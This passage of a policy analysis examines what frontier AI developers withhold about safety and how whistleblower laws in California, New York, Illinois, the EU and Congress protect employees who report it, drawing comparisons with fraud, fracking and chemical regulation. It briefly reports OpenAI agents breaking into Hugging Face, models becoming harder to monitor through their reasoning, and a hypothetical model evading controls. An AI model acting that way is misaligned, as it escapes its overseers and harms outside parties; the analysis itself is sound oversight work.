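The letter added little technical information. Korbak and colleagues mention that OpenAI had investigated why Astra-class models were less monitorable, meaning harder to oversee by reading their written reasoning. The drop in monitorability was already public. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI acknowledged in its own documentation that Astra was harder to monitor.

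The case matters more for its possible effect on outside reviews. The researchers say their contacts were an approved part of their jobs, so by their account they were not whistleblowers. If staff believe that a company may later treat such contact as misconduct, they will tell evaluators less, and an auditor will be a poorer substitute for a whistleblower. The researchers also say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. OpenAI could test this with an anonymous survey.

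Outsiders revealed several of the 2026 incidents before OpenAI did, so Nolan (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That conclusion is closer to the truth for incidents that stay inside the company.

### What a governance chart leaves out

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices in their frameworks. A company can do this accurately and still reveal very little about its safety culture. OpenAI, for example, set up a board safety committee in May 2024, with Altman among its leaders, weeks after dissolving Leike's team (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman had left the committee by September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

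These announcements showed that the chief executive no longer sat on the committee overseeing his own decisions, which made the committee more independent. Readers still could not tell whether it had ever delayed a model that managers wanted to release.

A warning that changes nothing may leave no record. For example, an engineer raises a doubt in a meeting, a manager says the schedule can't move, and nobody writes it down. If the law required the company to report such events, the manager who dismissed the doubt might well help write the report.

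Simple statistics would not solve this problem. If a developer had to publish how many safety concerns its staff raised each year, a count of three could mean that it had few problems or that staff were afraid to mention them, and a rise to 300 could mean that either danger or trust was growing. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for certain concerns, but it doesn't require them to publish how many they receive.

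Knowing who received each concern, how long they took to answer and whether a decision changed would be more useful than an organization chart. Before the Hugging Face breach, a chart would have shown that OpenAI had monitoring staff and people on call, but not that news of the agents' message board had not reached the right leaders.

### How nuclear power and aviation measure safety culture

The term "safety culture" came into wide use after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when an international group of nuclear experts used it to explain failures that faulty equipment alone could not explain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now lists nine traits of a healthy culture, including an environment in which staff feel free to raise concerns. The list is a policy statement and does not bind plants by itself, but plants regularly assess their own culture through surveys and interviews, and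 the NRC can ask for an independent assessment if a plant performs badly enough.

Surveys of this kind seem to reflect how safely a workplace operates. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analyzed answers from 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear plants. Plants whose staff described a better safety culture tended to do better on several measures of safety performance. This correlation doesn't show that culture caused the difference, since working at a well-run plant may lead people to describe its culture more favorably.

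Nuclear workers can also take concerns directly to the NRC, which protects their identities and publishes the number of allegations about each plant. The number alone is ambiguous, as it is for an AI developer, but the NRC can investigate the allegations and compare them with what its inspectors find.

Aviation relies heavily on confidential reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations they report within 10 days, unless the violation involves an accident or a crime. People can be frank partly because NASA has no power to punish them.

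Outsiders have also assessed safety culture at a single aviation company, Boeing. Congress ordered an expert review after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews, before reporting to the FAA in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture, and doubted whether Boeing's reporting channels protected people from retaliation. Many employees did not understand the safety management system that Boeing's documents described.

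These methods suggest that companies or regulators can measure safety culture without waiting for a whistleblower. Employees still supply the information, but with permission and without risking their careers. The methods would need some changes for AI companies. If a safety team has eight members, publishing its answers separately could identify individuals. An AI researcher may also be worried about how a future model will behave, which is harder for an investigator to confirm than the cracked pipe a nuclear worker can often point to.

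### Has anyone surveyed AI company staff?

No large AI developer appears to have published a staff survey about safety culture. The nearest evidence is a July 2026 open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. NPR reported that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed it. The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, according to Korbak and colleagues.

These numbers show that many insiders supported a position that could cost their employers money, but not what share of staff agreed, because nobody knows how many people saw the letter and decided not to sign. The letter also concerned the pace of development across the industry. Employees could support or oppose a slowdown whether or not they thought their own managers listened to warnings.

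Companies that already survey their staff about productivity could also ask whether they had raised a safety concern in the past year, whether anyone answered it, and whether the concern affected a decision. An outside body should run the survey and publish how many people it invited and how many replied. The sample would also have to be larger than the one in the Anthropic survey METR criticized.

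Owning equity could also bias employees' answers, because it gives them a reason to be reassuring even if nobody can identify them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Repeating the survey every year would help, because a constant bias would not easily explain a sudden fall in one company's results.

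### Weaknesses of employee accounts

Employees usually see only part of a company. In August 2024, Kokotajlo discussed the departure of many safety researchers from OpenAI. He could not speak for all of them, as Fortune (2024) noted, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AI as capable as people and was not ready for the consequences. His guess was worth hearing because he knew many of them, but some may have left for other reasons. An employee who works on one test may also see an alarming result and never learn that another team fixed the problem.

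Some employees who speak out have a grievance. Platformer describes a cycle at technology companies such as Meta, Google and Twitter, in which executives hire idealistic people to build safeguards, then lose interest and cut their funding. Some of those people then go public. A researcher who has lost funding may sincerely exaggerate the danger of the cut. But the people who did the work also know the most about what was cut, so their resentment is a better reason to check their claims than to ignore them.

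The employees who speak out also may not be representative of their colleagues. Most of the known cases involve safety staff, who are more likely than others to notice risks and worry about them. People who have left, or who can afford to lose equity, find it easier to talk. Satisfied employees have little reason to contact a journalist, which makes a company look worse than it is, but frightened employees also stay silent, which makes it look better. Without a survey, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

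Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that a sincere warning can prove little by itself. Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers called for new rules, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify.

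The posts that drew this attention mainly gave Coxon's judgment of the companies' priorities, which documents could not easily confirm or refute. A colleague's reply was more informative. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger is in a good position to know and had little to gain from saying it, but outsiders would need to see Anthropic's internal research plans to judge how literally to take the remark.

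An employee without documents can still make a claim that others can check. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India with an early form of GPT-4 before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Users in India may have noticed better answers, but they couldn't have known which model produced them or that the board hadn't approved the test. Microsoft first denied the claim, then confirmed it. Kokotajlo had named the product, the country and the board, so the company could check its own records.

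## Whether the law protects employees who disclose what is omitted

SB 53 protects some employees who report to the state, a federal authority or their own company, but it doesn't protect anyone who tells the public. The rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code, and older employment laws cover some cases they don't.

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer learns that a manager has switched off monitoring of an unreleased model to speed up an experiment. The model writes and runs code on the company's servers, and the public doesn't know it exists. Whether the engineer can safely report this depends mostly on the engineer's job and the wording of the company's framework.

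### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer whose job is to run the monitoring system is clearly covered. Coverage is doubtful for an engineer who maintains servers and only happens to notice that the logs have stopped.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the phrase could cover only part of a company's safety team or a substantial share of its staff. The chapter's own definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes a loss of property, so anyone who works on information security arguably helps to manage that risk. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally, which favors the broad reading, but an employee has to decide whether to speak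 before any court rules.

Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year. A company that chooses the annual notice must decide who gets it, so receiving one is good evidence that an employee is covered.

The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that early drafts also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. Dropping contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. But California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, so some workers labelled as contractors may qualify. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises developers to check that their contractors comply too, because the state defines "employee"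 broadly. The broad definition doesn't help METR's staff, because they work for METR and not for the developers it reviews.

### What can the engineer report, and to whom?

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

1. The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
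2. The developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

The second ground requires no minimum level of harm. If the company promises in its framework to monitor every internal model, switching off the monitoring violates the framework, and the engineer can report that even if nothing dangerous has happened. If the company has written only that it "uses monitoring where appropriate", there may be no violation to report. A vague framework therefore also reduces what employees can safely report. The ban on misleading statements could still help the engineer if the company kept telling the public that it monitored all its internal models.

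Without a violation, the engineer would have to rely on the first ground. A lack of monitoring isn't by itself a specific danger. The engineer would need a reason, such as tests in which the model had evaded controls and attacked important infrastructure, to think that it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Damage of more than $1 billion also counts as a catastrophic risk, but the danger must be to public health or safety, so a warning about a purely financial disaster might not qualify.

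The engineer can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the engineer, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so the chapter would not protect disclosures to an outside safety organization, the kind at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals. The list also doesn't include Cal OES, although it receives the company's summaries of risk from internal use. It is unclear whether "a federal authority" includes a member of Congress.

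An employee who reports to the Attorney General informs the state but not necessarily the public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about these disclosures. The annual report may show how many employees came forward and what kinds of problems they raised, but it is very unlikely to reveal that a particular company had stopped monitoring a particular model.

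LawAI doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The November lawsuit against OpenAI eases this concern because it relies partly on public nuisance law, which doesn't require a violation of SB 53. But the public nuisance theory is untested against AI developers.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

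This channel could be valuable in a company where warnings don't reach the right people, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Even if every manager in between thought the engineer's message unimportant, it would have to reach the board within about three months, though that is still slow when a model is running unmonitored.

An employee who reports anonymously may still be identified. If only six people knew that the monitoring was off, the company could probably guess who wrote the message, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid it to try. Covered employees may use the channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified them and retaliated.

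Covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. This guarantee doesn't clearly extend to a later investigation, but it makes LawAI's claim that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements slightly too strong.

### What happens if the company retaliates?

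SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees for making these reports, and from using contracts or policies to prevent the reports. If a company dismisses an engineer who made such a report five weeks earlier, the engineer must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

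This burden of proof favors employees, but it doesn't remove the main difficulty. The company might say it dismissed the engineer for copying confidential files, even if the engineer copied them to support the report. That defense would be stronger if the company could show that it had dismissed other people for the same conduct.

A court can order temporary relief while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. An early order may matter more than compensation years later to someone whose work visa or unvested equity depends on the job.

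The right to damages is less clear. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes SB 53 for not spelling out back pay or compensatory damages, while Greenberg Traurig thinks covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer. The drafting supports Luskin, because the Labor Code section that expressly preserves damages claims, section 1105, is in a different chapter from SB 53's whistleblower protections. But employees in California can also sue over dismissals that violate public policy, as Luskin acknowledges, so the engineer could probably recover lost pay.

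LawAI puts the state's maximum penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for failing to publish a compliant transparency report. The prospect of a lawsuit is a better deterrent, but Luskin points out that SB 53 still permits arbitration agreements. Arbitration is usually private, so it could also keep the public from learning through a court case what the engineer had reported.

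### Employees outside safety roles

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects every employee in California who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency, or to someone in the company who can investigate it. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection for employees who are not covered. Because a developer that breaches its framework now violates state law, an engineer who maintains servers could report the breach to the Attorney General or to Cal OES.

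This makes SB 53 much more useful to ordinary staff than its definition of a covered employee suggests. LawAI notes that, for the first time, employees have legal protection when they tell the authorities that a developer's statements about its safety framework are wrong. But section 1102.5 doesn't cover reports of dangers that violate no law. If the framework promises nothing about monitoring, an engineer who maintains servers has much less protection for reporting a problem with it than a colleague on the safety team who reports the same problem.

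### Reports that contain trade secrets

The company may say that an employee's report contains trade secrets. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. SB 53's chapter has no such exception, so the employees it covers are safer than other staff when a report includes technical documents.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives both groups immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal. The engineer could therefore show the monitoring logs to a lawyer, ask whether the company had broken its framework, and send the logs to the Attorney General.

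The immunity has limits that matter here:

- It doesn't cover a disclosure to a journalist, or to an outside evaluator such as METR.
- It refers to violations of law, so it may not cover a report about a danger that breaks no rule.
- It doesn't prevent dismissal, and the company could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, although a court might refuse to enforce one against a report to the authorities.

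The engineer can avoid much of this risk by reporting only that the monitoring is off, a fact that probably would not qualify as a trade secret.

### Is SB 53's protection too narrow?

The bill's final version disappointed several of its early supporters. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that narrowing the group of protected people threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that employees would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage.

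Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. That would be a good argument against protecting disclosures to the press, but it is a much weaker one against covering contractors or other staff, because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and people inside the company.

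State Senator Scott Wiener called the law a bold step because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that federal aviation, car and railroad laws had done this for years. Wiener's point still holds for California, whose general whistleblower law had not protected reports of lawful dangers.

SB 53 protects employees more broadly than some critics suggest. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt and needs only reasonable cause to believe in it, not proof. The Public Press describes the law as generally protecting employees only after harm has occurred, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, but most of the examples of past harm come from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who is covered, not what they may report. Any employee can report violations of SB 53, and the damage threshold doesn't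 apply to those reports, so Luskin overstates the problem in predicting that the qualifications will make the law "all but unusable".

The critics are right about dangers below the threshold. LawAI notes that SB 53 appears not to protect a warning about a risk of 49 deaths, or about even a large cyberattack if a human directs it. If the engineer thought the unmonitored model might break into a single company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, that fear alone would not be enough for protection.

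The blog post *More on SB 53* criticizes the whistleblower provisions, arguing that California already had significant protections and that the additions have "serious side-effects". Section 1102.5 did already protect employees who report violations of law, but it never covered dangers that break no law, which are common in a field with so few rules.

### New York and Illinois

Because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, employees in New York must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which in some ways protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports about violations of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, and LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough.

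If the engineer worked in New York, the job title wouldn't matter. The engineer would normally have to raise the problem with a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent danger and a supervisor who already knows about the problem and won't correct it. The second exception might well apply here, because a manager turned the monitoring off. From January 2027, breaches of the RAISE Act will also count as violations that the engineer can report.

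Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct. Illinois is another exception, because since January 2025 its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. When the framework requirements of SB 315 take effect in 2028, employees there will also be able to report a breach of those requirements as a violation of state law. They will be able to take concerns to the independent auditors too, but the auditors work for private firms that the developer hires, so telling one may not count as reporting to a government agency.

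These state laws generally protect people who work in the state, so employees can't choose whichever law is best. An engineer in San Francisco, for example, can't expect New York's law to apply just because the company also has an office there.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and people who work for suppliers, along with any of their relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. It also protects people who disclose trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports.

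An engineer in the company's Paris office could report the missing monitoring if they had reasonable grounds to believe it breached the AI Act. The act requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models, so switching off a safeguard could be a breach. The company might reply that the act doesn't apply to a model it uses only internally. That question is unsettled, so the engineer could be wrong about the law and still have had reasonable grounds.

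The directive can also protect an employee who goes to the press. The engineer could publish the information if the authorities hadn't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. The engineer could publish sooner if the breach might pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or have little chance of success. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 offers comparable protection for going to the press.

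The European rules give less protection to employees who report dangers that break no law, because the directive covers breaches. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice have additional commitments, and its safety and security chapter lists not retaliating against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The directive will help few people at the American developers' headquarters, because it depends on European national laws that would be hard to enforce against a dismissal in San Francisco.

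### Proposals in Congress

No federal law gives AI employees general whistleblower protection. Existing laws protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. If OpenAI and Anthropic become public companies, their staff could gain protection for reporting false statements to investors about monitoring, but not for reporting a lack of monitoring.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry. It would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General or any member of Congress about a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger"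 to public safety, public health or national security.

The engineer would first complain about retaliation to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to federal court if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. The employer couldn't use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

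Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the words about a failure to respond appropriately. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could point to any response, however superficial. In the engineer's case, the company might say it had replaced the monitoring with limits on the model's access. The problem is somewhat smaller than they suggest, because the bill also protects employees who reasonably believe the response was inadequate, even if they are wrong.

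Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. It doesn't cover violations of state law, so reporting a breach of an SB 53 framework would be protected only if the breach also involved a substantial danger. It doesn't protect evaluators who work for another organization and have no contract of their own with the developer. Nor does it protect public disclosure, even when reporting to the authorities has failed. It is also unclear whether double back pay would include unvested equity, which can be a large part of an AI researcher's compensation.

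The bill is still pending in both chambers, according to *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gives the protections their best chance of a vote. The original bill already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on it by adding them.

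The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, under a debate rule that also attached a disputed voting bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate's version failed to reach the floor, and POGO (2026), a government watchdog, noted in September that senators might negotiate with the House using only their committee's text. That would hurt the chances of an amendment proposed after the committee had finished, though negotiators could still add it. The bill remained unfinished on November 17 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). If Congress doesn't pass these proposals before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

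The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan proposal that was still a draft in August, also contains whistleblower protections. Writing that month, Sayidali and colleagues praised these protections "to an extent", but less warmly than those in Grassley's bill.

### Which omissions can employees safely report?

Whistleblower laws are of limited help because companies can lawfully keep much of the omitted information from the public. An employee who reports an improper redaction is reporting a violation, but one who reports what a proper redaction hides, or an evaluation that the company was free not to publish, has to show a danger instead.

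The law gives the least protection to disclosures about safety culture, although these make up most of the known disclosures by AI employees. A manager who ignores a warning or pushes for an early launch usually breaks no rule in SB 53, and the danger may be too indirect to count as specific. The engineer is in a better position than most because switching off monitoring is a definite event that an official can verify.

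The table shows how California law applies to each omission. The second column covers reports to a government agency, subject to the exception for trade secrets, and the third covers reports to the recipients that SB 53 lists.

| Omission | What any employee can report | What only a covered employee can report | What has no protection under these laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted passages | A redaction without a permitted reason | Properly redacted text that reveals a catastrophic danger | Publishing the redacted text |
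| Filings that only regulators see | A summary that leaves out an assessment it should cover | A catastrophic danger that an accurate filing describes | Giving the filing to a journalist |
| Internal models | A breach of the framework's rules on internal use | A catastrophic danger from a model whose use breaks no rule | Telling the public that the model exists |
| Unpublished evaluation results | A framework assessment missing from the transparency report | A result from outside the framework that reveals a catastrophic danger | A worrying result that shows neither a violation nor a catastrophic danger |
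| Safety culture | A breach of the governance practices in the framework | A lawful management decision that creates a specific catastrophic danger | Most complaints about ignored warnings or pressure to launch |

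## Evidence from other industries on who reveals what companies withhold

Gaps in whistleblower protection matter more if the public usually depends on employees to learn what companies withhold. Frontier AI has produced too few cases to measure how often it does. In older industries, researchers have counted who exposed corporate fraud and how often companies claimed trade secrecy. The Boeing 737 MAX is also a well-documented safety case.

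### Who exposes corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from lawsuits in which shareholders said a company had misled them, and left out those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they read about 800 news articles to work out who first revealed the problem. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so some of these "frauds" may have been honest mistakes.

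The company's own managers or board revealed 64 of the cases. Other people exposed the remaining 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
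| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group, but still only about 17 percent. That is a rough upper limit on the share that only employees could have exposed, because others exposed the rest and might later have exposed some of the frauds that employees reported.

The upper limit on employees' share could be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the people who got the credit. Dyck and colleagues credit the media only when an article cites no other source for the information, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden tips. If employees had supplied the tips for all 20 cases credited to the media, their share would rise to 30 percent.

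Both figures cover only frauds that came to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that only a third of corporate frauds do so in normal times. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, because extra scrutiny of those companies made existing frauds more likely to surface. In most of the frauds that stayed hidden, some employees probably knew what was happening and may have been the only people who could have exposed it. The two figures can't show how often that was true.

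Employees exposed a somewhat larger share of the frauds in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. It covers 2,402 cases, mostly of people defrauding the organizations they worked for. Tips led to the detection of 43 percent of the frauds, according to Professional Security (2026), and 55 percent of the tips came from employees, so employees exposed roughly 24 percent of all the frauds. Customers provided 21 percent of the tips and vendors 11 percent. Internal audits, the next most common method, uncovered about a third as many frauds as tips did, CFO Brew reports.

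The employer was the victim in these cases, so it had good reason to welcome a tip. An AI researcher who reports that managers hid a test result is instead accusing the employer. The survey is therefore good evidence that staff notice wrongdoing, but weak evidence that they would report it to a regulator or the public.

The earlier study is a weaker guide to private companies, because short sellers, analysts, shareholders and the SEC, who mainly watch companies with publicly traded shares, exposed 58 of its 152 cases. Without those 58 cases, employees would have exposed 28 percent of the rest. This adjustment is crude, since somebody else might eventually have exposed the same frauds, but it suggests that employees matter more at private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in September 2026, while Google and Meta have long been public. Even at a public company, a short seller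 has no reason to reveal a hidden test result unless the news would lower the share price, and news that a model is dangerously capable might raise it.

Financial fraud is also easier to detect from outside. An analyst can compare a company's reported profits with its cash, its debts and its competitors' results. Outsiders have no similar way to check an unpublished evaluation of a model that only the company's staff can use.

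### Do rewards or legal protection bring employees forward?

Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds in their sample, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

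The health care figure represents only 7 of 17 cases, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Dyck and colleagues tested two other explanations, that staff in regulated industries are quicker to report wrongdoing and that health care companies have fewer layers of management, and neither accounted for the difference. The rewards also don't seem to have encouraged baseless lawsuits, since a smaller share of the health care suits failed the study's tests for a serious claim.

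SB 53 offers employees no share of the penalties. If it did, a reward of this kind would come to $150,000 to $300,000 per violation at the law's maximum penalty, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. California would have to raise its penalties considerably before a percentage of them could offset a loss that large.

Legal protection has a weaker record. In July 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which strengthened protection against dismissal for employees who report fraud at public companies. The act also required those companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting. Employees exposed 18 percent of the frauds that ended before the act and 13 percent of those that ended after it.

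The later figure is based on just five employee cases and the sample ends in 2004, so the comparison doesn't show that the protections failed. It does give some reason to doubt that SB 53's similar protections will be enough by themselves. Dyck and colleagues suggest that a law protecting someone's current job does little about hostile colleagues or lost promotions. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name became public, they reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties changed significantly.

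Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period. Sarbanes-Oxley stopped audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited and gave independent directors the power to hire and fire auditors. Dyck and colleagues can't separate the effects of these rules from those of the scandals, which made auditors more worried about being sued. Still, the increase suggests auditors find more when they depend less on the managers they are checking.

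This may be relevant to Illinois, where AI developers will choose their own auditors. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15 percent when someone else outside the company exposed it. AI auditors will also start without the detailed standards that financial auditors have developed over decades, so they will probably miss more at first.

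### Trade secrets in fracking

Fracking companies inject water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. Many states require them to list the chemicals on FracFocus, a public registry. Every state except California lets companies withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, usually with little or no official review. SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom to decide what to redact.

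Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, found that companies had withheld 18 percent of the individual chemical entries on 108,137 forms from the registry. Because each form lists many chemicals, around 87 percent of forms had at least one withheld. The same distinction would matter in counting AI redactions, since nearly every framework could have a redaction even if companies had removed very little text.

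Withholding also became more common. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2023), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, found that the share of forms with at least one secret chemical rose from 79.3 percent in 2014 to 87.5 percent in 2022.

FracFocus tried to reduce withholding by changing its form. Companies had argued that a full list of each product's ingredients would let competitors copy the product, so from 2016 the standard form let them list all the chemicals together, without showing which product contained which. At first companies withheld a chemical less often on the new forms (76 percent) than on the old ones (93 percent), but by the end of 2018 they did so slightly more often on the new forms (88 percent, compared with 85 percent). Some companies may have worried that even a combined list would help competitors, but the result suggests that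 many withheld chemicals out of habit or because nobody stopped them.

California banned trade secret claims on these forms in 2014. Underhill and colleagues found such claims on only 8 of the state's 2,253 forms, and all eight concerned offshore wells or work that began just before the ban. Companies evidently kept fracking in California without the exemption, although some may have kept their newest products out of the state. California allows AI developers a form of secrecy that it denies to fracking companies. The comparison isn't exact, because a state can require companies to name each chemical, while an AI developer can leave information out of a document instead of redacting it.

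Employees of a drilling company often couldn't reveal a withheld chemical, because the company files the form but its suppliers make the secrecy claims and may not tell it what their products contain. Outside researchers have tested water near wells and found chemicals associated with fracking, but they can't study a chemical's health effects without knowing what it is. AI developers make their own models, so their employees are more likely than a drilling company's to know what their employer is withholding.

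### What happened when a regulator had to check

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they manufacture a new chemical. For decades they could mark almost anything in these notices as confidential. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that about 95 percent of the notices contained some information the company claimed as confidential. The EPA could challenge these claims but lacked the staff to do it often. It challenged about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

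Some companies gave up a confidentiality claim as soon as an official asked about it. But the EPA chose claims it already suspected were improper, so this doesn't mean that nearly all confidentiality claims were baseless.

*Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) describes a 1992 study for the EPA that found similar problems. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for more disclosure. In one case, a company that had reported a "highly unusual" health effect asked the EPA to keep its name and the chemical's identity secret, to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern". An AI developer might want to redact a monitoring system's failure rate for the same reason.

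The 1992 study also compared these notices with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution. In 1988 companies made 23 trade secret claims on more than 70,000 forms for the register, or about 0.03 percent. They had to justify each claim when they made it and have a senior official certify it, and they faced penalties if it was false. Part of the difference is probably that new chemicals involve more real secrets than pollution reports do. But the rules seem to have mattered too. The share of new-chemical notices that kept the chemical's identity secret rose from about 70 percent in 1979–1982 to 92 percent in 1990, after the EPA stopped asking companies to justify their claims in advance.

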